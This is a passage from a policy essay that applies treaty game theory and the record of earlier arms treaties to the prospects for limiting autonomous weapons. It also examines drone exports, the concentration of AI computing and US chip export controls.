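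Barrett's discouraging general conclusion is that a self-enforcing treaty will attract many members only when full cooperation would bring small gains. If each state lost 8 by restraining itself in this example, the treaty would need nine members to be worthwhile, and nine would join, but universal restraint would leave each state only 2 better off.

### Adding a rival

Military restraint differs from cutting pollution because a rival can exploit it. Barrett's model doesn't include this, but it is easy to add. Suppose a member loses an additional *d* if its rival stays outside and keeps the weapons that the member has given up. In the treaty of five, that member receives 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.5, it still gains 0.5 and stays. If *d* is more than 1, it does better to leave, the membership falls to four, and the treaty lapses for everyone.

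Another state might take the vacant place if it had no rival outside the treaty. But if the ten states form five pairs of rivals, any treaty of five must include at least one state whose rival is outside, because five is an odd number. No treaty of five can then survive once *d* exceeds 1.

A treaty of six could survive if its members were three complete pairs of rivals. No member would lose *d*, and each would gain 2. If one state left in the hope of receiving 5, its rival would be exposed and would leave too. The remaining four would then have no reason to continue, and the first state to leave would end up with 0. Rivalry can therefore strengthen a treaty that includes both rivals, though it can destroy one that splits them.

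This result supports India's wish to include everyone, but it also shows how hard that wish is to fulfil. India's main rivals are Pakistan and China. China's main rival is the United States, whose other main rival is Russia. If *d* is high for each of them, a treaty that includes India has to include all of these states, and any one of them can prevent it. On these assumptions, the argument for consensus implies that the great powers decide whether there is a treaty.

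### What the example omits

Real states differ. Brazil faces no hostile neighbour and would give up little, while the United States would give up much more and its restraint would benefit many more people. A treaty could therefore have far more than five members and still achieve less than the example suggests, because the states most willing to join would contribute the least.

The example also assumes that everyone can see who is restraining themselves. A government that secretly let its drones attack without approval would still get the benefits of membership, and other members would find this hard to detect. Suspicion of such cheating could end a treaty even if no member cheated.

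In the example, members can reward or punish others only by ending the treaty. In practice, they can also offer outsiders technology, training or trade, or withhold them. Barrett later argued that trade restrictions on outsiders helped bring nearly every country into the treaty that protects the ozone layer. States that oppose autonomous weapons could similarly refuse to buy arms from companies that make them, though this would be costly for the many European armies that buy Israeli equipment.

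States also have reasons to act that are not in the table. A government may accept limits because its citizens or officers believe that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and it would then keep to those limits whatever its neighbours did. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory is about how such beliefs form and spread, while Barrett's takes them as given.

### Wide membership or strong rules

A treaty can attract reluctant states by requiring less of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states obey most of their treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. Other scholars had concluded from this high compliance that enforcement matters little. The paper measures a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise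 have done, and argues that deep agreements need enforcement because states are more tempted to cheat when they have to give up more.

Their argument points to a risk in the Geneva talks. If the expert group produces an instrument that restates humanitarian law, all 128 parties might accept and follow it without any army changing what it does. Løvold reports that under the draft from late in the week of the review conference, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Israel, which considers existing law sufficient, could accept most of that.

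The UN resolutions show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Concessions won India's vote in 2025, but Stop Killer Robots called the resulting text a "modest approach" and extremely disappointing. The concessions did not keep the votes of the United States or Israel, and the stronger 2026 text won the same share of support in committee. Non-binding resolutions can evidently use firmer wording without losing many votes. Treaties probably have less room for this, because each clause has consequences for the governments that sign.

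*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three scholars, suggests a way around the problem. If the states that most want strong rules agree on them first and admit others later, the rules are likely to be stronger than if everyone negotiates together from the start, because reluctant states must then accept or refuse a finished agreement. This is close to Human Rights Watch's proposal. The approach works best when the first members benefit immediately from one another's restraint, as members of a trade area do. It is less promising if the first members have no autonomous weapons to give up, because latecomers would lose nothing by staying outside.

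### Do outsiders change their conduct anyway?

The ten-state example can include the campaigners' hopes as a reputational penalty, *s*, for each state outside the treaty while it is in force. An outsider to the treaty of five then receives 5 − *s* instead of 5, and would receive 2 if it joined, so it joins if *s* is more than 3. The same threshold applies as the treaty grows, so a stigma that strong would draw in all ten states, and each would receive 6.

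The dispute between campaigners and defenders of consensus is therefore largely about whether *s* or *d* is bigger for the states that matter, and nobody has measured either. Both values will also differ between countries. A government that depends on European customers or allies may feel a lot of stigma, whereas Russia probably feels little. India's fear of leaving itself exposed to China is likely to outweigh both.

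An outsider might also change its conduct without joining a treaty. India is outside the ban on anti-personnel mines but says it observes a moratorium on exporting them. It declared the moratorium in 1996, the year before states adopted the treaty, so stigma from the treaty cannot explain the decision, though the wider campaign against mines may have influenced it. To show that a treaty changes outsiders, researchers need to find states that altered what they made, sold or used after its adoption, and to rule out other reasons, such as the weapon becoming obsolete.

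### Can one outsider undo the benefit?

In the example, each state's restraint adds 1 for everyone, so partial membership produces a partial benefit. Barrett pointed out in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that some international problems work differently. Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop the disease, because one remaining outbreak could have spread it again.

Some limits on autonomous weapons are useful even if some states refuse to join, while others can fail because of a single holdout. If 120 states never let a machine choose a person as a target, civilians in those states' wars are safer whatever Russia does. A rule to keep such weapons from armed groups is much more fragile, since a single willing exporter could defeat it. Restraint between two rivals fails if either refuses.

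Campaigners tend to describe the first kind of benefit, and defenders of consensus the others. A single treaty could put its limits on use into effect with any number of members, while its limits on production, which Human Rights Watch also wants, could wait until named producers had joined. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, has a similar clause requiring 44 listed states to ratify it before it takes effect. It is still not in force because some of them, including India, Pakistan, Israel and the United States, have not ratified it.

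## What other arms treaties show about states that stay outside

Four earlier treaties, on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, show how outsiders respond to a rule that most states accept. Some of the states that mattered most stayed outside each one. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons expect states that don't sign it to gradually follow its rules anyway. But an outsider's conduct can also persuade members to leave a treaty.

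| State | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Landmine ban, 1997 | Cluster munitions ban, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Outside | Member | Outside | Outside |
| Israel | Outside | Signed, not ratified | Outside | Outside |
| Brazil | Member since 1998 | Member | Member | Outside |
| Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Member | Member | Outside | Outside |
| Kuwait, Oman, Qatar | Member | Member | Member | Outside |
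| Pakistan | Outside | Member | Outside | Outside |
| South Korea | Member | Member | Outside | Outside |
| Türkiye | Member | Member | Member | Outside |

Israel is the only state in the table that belongs to none of the four treaties. The Gulf states split over landmines, much as they did over autonomous weapons in 2023. Türkiye abstains in votes on autonomous weapons but gave up its landmines, while South Korea votes in favour but has kept its landmines. A government's position on one weapon is therefore a weak guide to its position on another.

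### Landmines: fewer producers, but continued use

The landmine ban forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. In November 2025 it had 166 members, and 31 states had not joined, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out, so the ban resembles the kind of treaty campaigners want for autonomous weapons.

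More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four outside the Mine Ban Treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines still lists twelve states outside the treaty as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight have not promised to stop for good.

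The record on use is worse. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, four governments outside the treaty laid mines: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. As far as the campaign could establish, the other 27 did not, but most of them were not fighting a war in which mines would have helped. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, laid mines in at least thirteen countries, including India and Pakistan. Homemade mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type.

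India attends meetings of the Mine Ban Treaty's members as an observer but has not accepted the treaty's ban on anti-personnel mines. In its 2025 statement, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN supported eliminating these mines once armies have affordable alternatives. India has nevertheless abstained on the annual UN resolution about the treaty every year since 1997. It defends its position by citing its export moratorium and its end to undetectable mines, but these measures leave its army free to lay mines on its own borders. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the army laid about two million mines along the frontier with Pakistan, by outside estimates.

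Like India's, the American and Israeli export moratoriums, of 1992 and 1994, predate the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them. American policy after 1997 is better evidence of its influence. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, restored it in 2020 after the first Trump administration relaxed its policy, and removed it again in 2022. That year the Biden administration promised that, except on the Korean Peninsula, it would not help anyone do what the treaty prohibits, so the United States was defining its policy partly by a treaty it refused to join. The treaty had shaped what Washington considered normal, but it did not stop the same administration from sending anti-personnel mines in 2024 to Ukraine, an ally in urgent need and a member of the treaty.

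In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower studied how treaties influence states that don't join them. He compared the landmine ban with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, both of which the United States, Russia and China declined to join, and traced how governments changed their conduct and justified it. He found that both treaties altered what states expected of one another and that outsiders, including the United States, adjusted their behaviour in response. The United States has used anti-personnel mines only once since the Gulf War of 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002.

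Bower's method shows well how officials came to see mines as a problematic weapon that needed justifying, but it is less good at separating the treaty's effect from the falling usefulness of mines to a rich army with precision weapons. He also wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which led to the most widespread use of these mines in decades.

UN votes on the treaty also give a mixed picture. In 1997 the General Assembly supported it by 142 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. By 2024 the count was 173 to 1, with 14 abstentions, and more than a dozen states had joined after voting yes for several years. This offers some hope that India's yes vote on autonomous weapons could lead it to join a treaty on them. But two of those states, Estonia and Finland, have since left the treaty they joined.

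### Why five members left the landmine ban

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to withdraw. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. With Lebanon joining in the meantime, the treaty now has 162 members, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearing charity MAG.

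Military need does not fully explain the decision to leave the mine ban treaty. In 2022 Finland's military said it did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving. Their commander said other weapons could do the same job more efficiently, and that minefields need constant watching. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that his forces could defend the country without leaving the treaty. The main change in the following months was in how politicians judged the threat, and perhaps in their wish to show Russia that they would hold nothing back.

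Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals. A threatening neighbour therefore made leaving more likely but not inevitable.

The withdrawals have led to plans for new landmines. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Zaghloul contrasts the purchase with Finland's support for international controls on AI. Lithuania and Poland have also said they will make mines.

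In July 2025, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of its war with Russia. The treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and has no provision for suspension, and a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. Ukraine argues that Russia's invasion fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Ukraine joined. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that governments wrote the ban for wartime. The campaign has the better legal argument, but Ukraine has little reason to heed it while Russian forces use at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine on Ukrainian territory.

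For about a decade, Poland and Finland gave up mines that Russia kept, because they thought war with Russia unlikely. In 2025 they moved to leave the mine ban treaty because they thought the risk had grown, although the treaty itself had not changed. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join could likewise attract European members while war seemed unlikely, and lose them as quickly if their estimate of the risk changed.

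### Cluster munitions and the war in Ukraine

The ban on cluster munitions has 112 members, and 12 more states have signed but not ratified it. Russia, China, the United States and Ukraine never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Five states outside the treaty used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Iran fired them into Israel repeatedly in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in a border conflict. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87 per cent of the casualties whose status researchers could establish were civilians.

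The treaty members' clean record is impressive, although many of them had no cluster munitions or no war in which to use them. Human Rights Watch found evidence of cluster munition production in nine countries, all outside the treaty. They include India, Israel and South Korea, as well as Poland and Romania, which belong to NATO and the European Union.

Arms transfers show most clearly how stigma affects states outside a treaty, and the limits of that effect. In 2016, the Obama administration suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia after evidence emerged that the Saudi-led coalition had used American-made ones in Yemen. A few months later, Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them, partly because the political climate made it hard to get sales approved. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia belonged to the Convention on Cluster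 Munitions, and campaigners had predicted that its stigma would affect states that stayed outside.

American buyers had become cautious about cluster munitions because of scandal over a distant war, but they became willing again when the weapons helped a country they wanted to win. The United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine in the summer of 2023, as Brussels Signal's *Lithuania officially pulls out of international convention banning cluster bombs* (2025) notes. Some of the shipments reportedly crossed Germany, a member of the ban. Türkiye has since disclosed plans to send its own. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and deliver them to the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026), which also reports signs of North Korean deliveries to Russia.

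On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions ban. It cited Russia's use of the weapons and its own need for every available means of deterrence. The ICRC called the withdrawal unprecedented because no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before. Twelve days later Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban. The first withdrawal may have made the second easier to consider, though the threat from Russia is enough to explain both.

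Human Rights Watch (2025) still regards the stigma against cluster munitions as the greatest achievement of the convention banning them. During the negotiations, several governments wanted exemptions for cluster munitions that they considered safe. Campaigners shifted the burden of proof to those governments by asking them to show that a particular weapon was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm. Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearing organisation, had found that about a tenth of the small bombs failed to explode, and that a quarter of those designed to self-destruct did not do so as intended. The expert group in Geneva could usefully write the same requirement for proof into the rules on autonomous weapons. Israel would then have to prove its claim that these weapons can reduce civilian harm.

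### The nuclear outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not prevented states outside it from building them. But Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, France and China were also outside the treaty in 1990, and all five had joined by 1998. South Africa dismantled six completed bombs before joining, while France and China joined as recognised nuclear powers.

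Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains its members is hard to establish, because governments that never wanted a bomb had no reason to refuse to join. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) uses each state's record on many other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make legal commitments, and compares states with similar inclinations. Members of the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment cannot remove all the bias, since a government with a secret weapons programme might join every treaty except this one, but the result makes it less plausible that the treaty merely reflected what states would have done anyway.

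American pressure helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions look ineffective because governments that depend on the United States abandon their nuclear plans before Washington imposes any. The states that do face sanctions care less about American trade and aid. This suggests that by the time a treaty is well established, the states still outside it are mostly those least responsive to pressure.

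Outsiders also changed the rules for other states. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. From 1992 they generally refused to supply any state, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that did not allow international inspections of all its nuclear sites. India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons programme, and it had little access to foreign reactors and uranium for more than three decades after the test.

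Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Under a 1969 understanding, the United States would not press it to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as it did not test or declare them. In 2025 the General Assembly reaffirmed by 145 votes to 6, with 30 abstentions, that Israel's accession is important for the region, the United Nations reported. Such resolutions have had no visible effect on Israel's arsenal. The treaty may be part of the reason Israel stays silent about its weapons, since open possession would make it easier for its neighbours to justify their own.

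The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is closer to what campaigners propose for autonomous weapons. A majority of states wrote it without the states that have nuclear weapons. By October 2025 it had 74 members, but none of the nuclear-armed states had joined, and nearly all of them were modernising their arsenals.

### Did India's nuclear exemption reward holding out?

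In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual condition that buyers accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The United States had lobbied for the exemption, while Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted it until the last days. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear programmes, put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export rules.

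India later joined three other groups that coordinate export controls: one on missiles in 2016, one on conventional arms and related technology in 2017, and one on chemical and biological materials in 2018. China has blocked India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The bargain helped strengthen the rules by giving India commercial reasons to keep its export controls strict. Pakistan had shown how much damage one exporter can do when the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, though India had done nothing comparable. India also remains outside the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons, but in 2025 it said that its export controls already met that treaty's objectives.

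The exemption did not limit India's arsenal. Critics warned that imported uranium for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs, and the eight reactors outside the arrangement could still produce plutonium for weapons. SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in early 2025. It is unclear how much of that growth depended on the exemption, since India was already expanding its arsenal. Pakistan demanded the same treatment and did not get it. It cited the deal when it blocked talks on ending production of fissile material, and China later sold Pakistan more reactors despite the group's rules.

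India gained from staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it obtained nuclear trade that other states had secured only by giving up nuclear weapons. Some feared that others would copy India, but so far no member has left the treaty to seek a similar deal, partly because few could endure 34 years of restrictions while waiting for one. India's size also made it a special case, and Israel and Pakistan have no exemption.

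A similar bargain on AI would offer a holdout access to chips, models or technical cooperation in return for specific limits. India, which complains that technology is rationed, might find that attractive. The nuclear precedent suggests governments should ask for limits on the holdout's own weapons at the start, because in 2008 the nuclear suppliers gave up their main leverage in return for export controls and partial inspections.

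### How Brazil and Argentina joined together

Brazil joined the nuclear treaty without a comparable reward. In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina, then regional rivals, each ran nuclear programmes without full international inspection. Relations improved as military rule ended, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's previously secret enrichment plants.

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, to inspect their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Later that year the two governments accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998.

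Argentina and Brazil dealt with their fear of each other before they accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had criticised for decades. In Barrett's example with rivals added, this kind of paired restraint makes a treaty stable. But the mutual inspections came after political relations had improved, so they probably did more to secure the reconciliation than to cause it. India and Pakistan have had no similar improvement. They still exchange lists of their nuclear sites each January under an agreement not to attack those sites, so hostile neighbours can sometimes sustain a narrow arrangement.

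### Why India gave up chemical weapons

India is a founding member of the 1993 chemical weapons ban. In 1992, India and Pakistan had signed a joint declaration that they had no such weapons. In 1997, after joining the treaty, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent, which it finished destroying under international inspection in 2009.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence that India's objections to unequal rules are sincere. It gives every member the same duties, and the United States and Russia had to destroy much larger stockpiles than India did. It also includes inspections, which voluntary declarations lack. India ratified it in 1996 without waiting for its rival Pakistan, which ratified a year later.

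India had other reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, which would have hurt India's large chemical industry. Mustard agent was also of limited use to India's army because the country could already build nuclear weapons. Equal rules may have been necessary for India to join, but accepting them also meant giving up little.

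Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. Its officials cited chemical weapons in neighbouring states, especially Syria and Egypt. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, but Israel's position did not change. Egypt refuses to join while Israel stays outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so each government can cite the other's refusal. Negotiators who want Israel to accept limits on autonomous weapons could likewise find the issue tied to other weapons.

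The Chemical Weapons Convention is almost universal, with 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But membership has not guaranteed compliance. UN investigators found that Syria used sarin again in 2017, four years after it joined. Israel, which never ratified the convention, has not faced a comparable finding, and it accepts the older rule from 1925 against using chemical weapons in war. A state outside a treaty can therefore obey its central rule when it already regards the conduct as unacceptable.

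### Where the comparison with AI fails

Mines and chemical weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count. Members of the landmine ban report how many mines they have destroyed, and chemical inspectors weigh the agent before it is burned or neutralised. Autonomy depends largely on software, which a government can copy at almost no cost. An inspector might find that a drone cannot attack without an operator's approval, but a software update could remove that limit the next day. Destroying a stockpile would not solve this problem either, because the same drones might be lawful in one mode and prohibited in another.

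Evidence about an AI-guided attack is also harder to collect than evidence about mines. Factory markings on mines in Ukraine showed that Russia had made some of them as recently as 2021. Physical evidence can still be disputed. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines on their border, and Cambodia said they were old. A British expert who studied photographs judged that the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months. To learn whether a person had approved a drone's target, investigators would need records from the drone's computer, which the attacking army would control.

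*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, compares modern weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widespread, that access exposes more commercial and military secrets. AI presents both problems, since it is widely used in the civilian economy and the software that lets a delivery drone recognise an obstacle resembles the software that lets an armed drone recognise a vehicle. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Vaynman, had already argued that monitoring strong enough to reveal cheating can also reveal a state's weaknesses to its enemy.

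Nuclear exporters could restrain India because only a few countries supplied reactors and uranium. Small armed drones use cheap commercial parts, and many people can program them, so a group of suppliers would have much less to withhold. Advanced AI may be an exception, because a few companies make the best chips.

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They thought it had borrowed too much from those campaigns, which targeted a definable weapon and could point to visible suffering. They recommended focusing on human control instead of a category of weapon. They also recommended relying more on the ethical objection to machines killing people than on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians,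 because better technology could make that claim false. The ICRC's proposal to ban targeting people and limit other uses partly follows this logic. Rules like these do not require anyone to count weapons, but they still depend on finding out how an army used them.

The largest difference between autonomous weapons and the weapons covered by earlier treaties may be their military value. Many armies gave up landmines and chemical weapons when they had better ways to do the same job, as Latvia's commander said of mines in 2024. The states that returned to mines did so when a nearby war made them look useful again. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful to armies, partly because electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so a government that renounced them now would give up a growing advantage.

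## Whether states outside the rules could undermine AI safety

A government that gave up autonomous weapons would have to consider who could still sell them to its enemies. Israel, Türkiye and the UAE all export or pass on armed drones. All three have signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids members to supply weapons they know the buyer will use for war crimes. Frontier AI is different because none of the holdouts trains the most capable models, and a state that wanted to catch up would need chips whose sale the United States largely controls.

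### From arms producer to buyer

In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a weapon that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source without an operator's approval. In 2004 China sent its Harpys back to Israel for work that American officials regarded as an upgrade. The United States pressed Israel to keep them, and Israel eventually returned them without upgrading them. A Chinese company later marketed a very similar munition. American pressure prevented an upgrade but came too late to stop the design from spreading.

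| System | Who supplied it | Documented buyers or users | Autonomy that public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Israel | China, India, South Korea, Türkiye | Finds and attacks radars by itself |
| Harop | Israel | Azerbaijan, India | Can home in on a radar by itself or follow an operator; armies rarely disclose which mode they used |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Türkiye | Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Ukraine and many others | Takes off and lands by itself; an operator chooses the target and fires |
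| Kargu-2 | Türkiye | Forces in Libya | Disputed between a UN panel and the manufacturer |
| Wing Loong II, made in China | The UAE | Forces in eastern Libya | An operator chooses the target and fires |

Only the Harpy clearly meets the Geneva expert group's description of an autonomous weapon, and it attacks radars, not people. The Kargu-2 case would matter more for a treaty because people were the reported targets, but the UN panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone without an operator's order. The evidence that a holdout has exported a weapon that finds and attacks people by itself therefore comes from one disputed case.

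Exported drones have done serious harm under human control. In January 2022 an Ethiopian air strike on a camp for displaced people in Tigray killed more than 50 civilians, and Human Rights Watch identified remnants of a Turkish guided bomb that the TB2 drone carries. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered that strike, even if Türkiye and Ethiopia had both joined.

The documented Emirati transfers, including the drones in Libya, involve weapons that other countries made. Amnesty International concluded in May 2025 that the UAE had also almost certainly passed Chinese guided bombs and howitzers to Sudan, where a paramilitary force is fighting the army. The UAE denies arming that force. The evidence about EDGE's own autonomous munitions comes mostly from its marketing.

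Suppliers of parts can slow an exporter down. In 2021 Canada cancelled export permits for the targeting cameras on Baykar's drones after finding that Azerbaijan had used them in its war with Armenia. Baykar switched to a Turkish camera.

The United States has instead eased its export controls on the UAE. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* that it would end restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the old rules had limited American help with drones that could fly 300 kilometres or more. The Emirati armed forces can now also buy many controlled goods without individual licences. That approval excludes state-owned companies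 such as EDGE, but EDGE still benefits from the end of the drone restrictions.

An army may not need an exporter to get drones that choose their own targets. Both armies in Ukraine fit cheap drones with software that keeps steering towards a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The pilot still picks the target. An army that wanted to remove that step would need different software, which it could write itself or copy.

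### Where the computing and the leading models are

The computing power behind frontier AI is much more concentrated than drone production. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production data. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

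Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Some of their machines are abroad, so a country can host a large data centre without controlling it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activity within a country from that of companies headquartered there, and notes that neither gives the country's government control.

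China ranks a distant second to the United States. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 were Chinese (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

The United States and China also account for nearly all the computing used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. Almost all of that computing depends on chips from a single manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

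Most of those chips rely on American designs and equipment, which gives Washington the legal basis to control their sale to other countries. The table shows how the controls applied to the holdouts at the end of November 2026.

| State | Does a local buyer of advanced AI chips need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| India, Israel | Generally not |
| Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer is an American company |
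| UAE | Not if the buyer is a government agency, one of two approved Emirati AI companies or a listed American company |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes; the state-owned company Humain has approval for up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar | Yes |

### Hosting developers who want to avoid limits

A developer could avoid a safety rule by training its model in a country that has none. Chinese companies have done something similar to avoid American export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting computing power over the internet was not an export, so foreign data centres could legally serve Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the January 2025 chip rules, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's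 owner, was a top customer of several American cloud companies, and that China could also use data centres in the Middle East, Brazil and especially Malaysia.

Other chips reached China illegally. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips there. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Trade records suggest that Malaysia was one route. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A government can weaken a rule just by not checking what passes through its ports.

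These cases concern export controls. No developer is known to have moved its training abroad to escape a safety rule, partly because few binding safety rules exist. The main exception, the European Union's AI Act, applies to models that companies offer in the EU regardless of where they were trained, so companies could not avoid it by moving training abroad.

In November 2026 BIS restricted renting as well. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies to linked sites combined as well as to single sites. An H100 scores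 about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar performance. The limit therefore covers training runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it or require more licences. Brazil is one of five countries that now need licences for the chips themselves because the United States sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China.

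The two Emirati companies that can buy chips without a licence must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their licence-free status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming American means. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* lists G42 and its cloud business, Core42, among the beneficiaries.

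The chip export approvals that G42 and Humain received in November 2025 depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish these requirements.

The published conditions concern theft and diversion, not what a customer trains on the chips. The November rule aims to stop companies from "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It applies equally to careful and reckless Chinese developers. American controls therefore make it hard for a holdout to host Chinese developers, but they would not stop it from hosting a developer from the United States or the Gulf that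 had skipped its safety tests.

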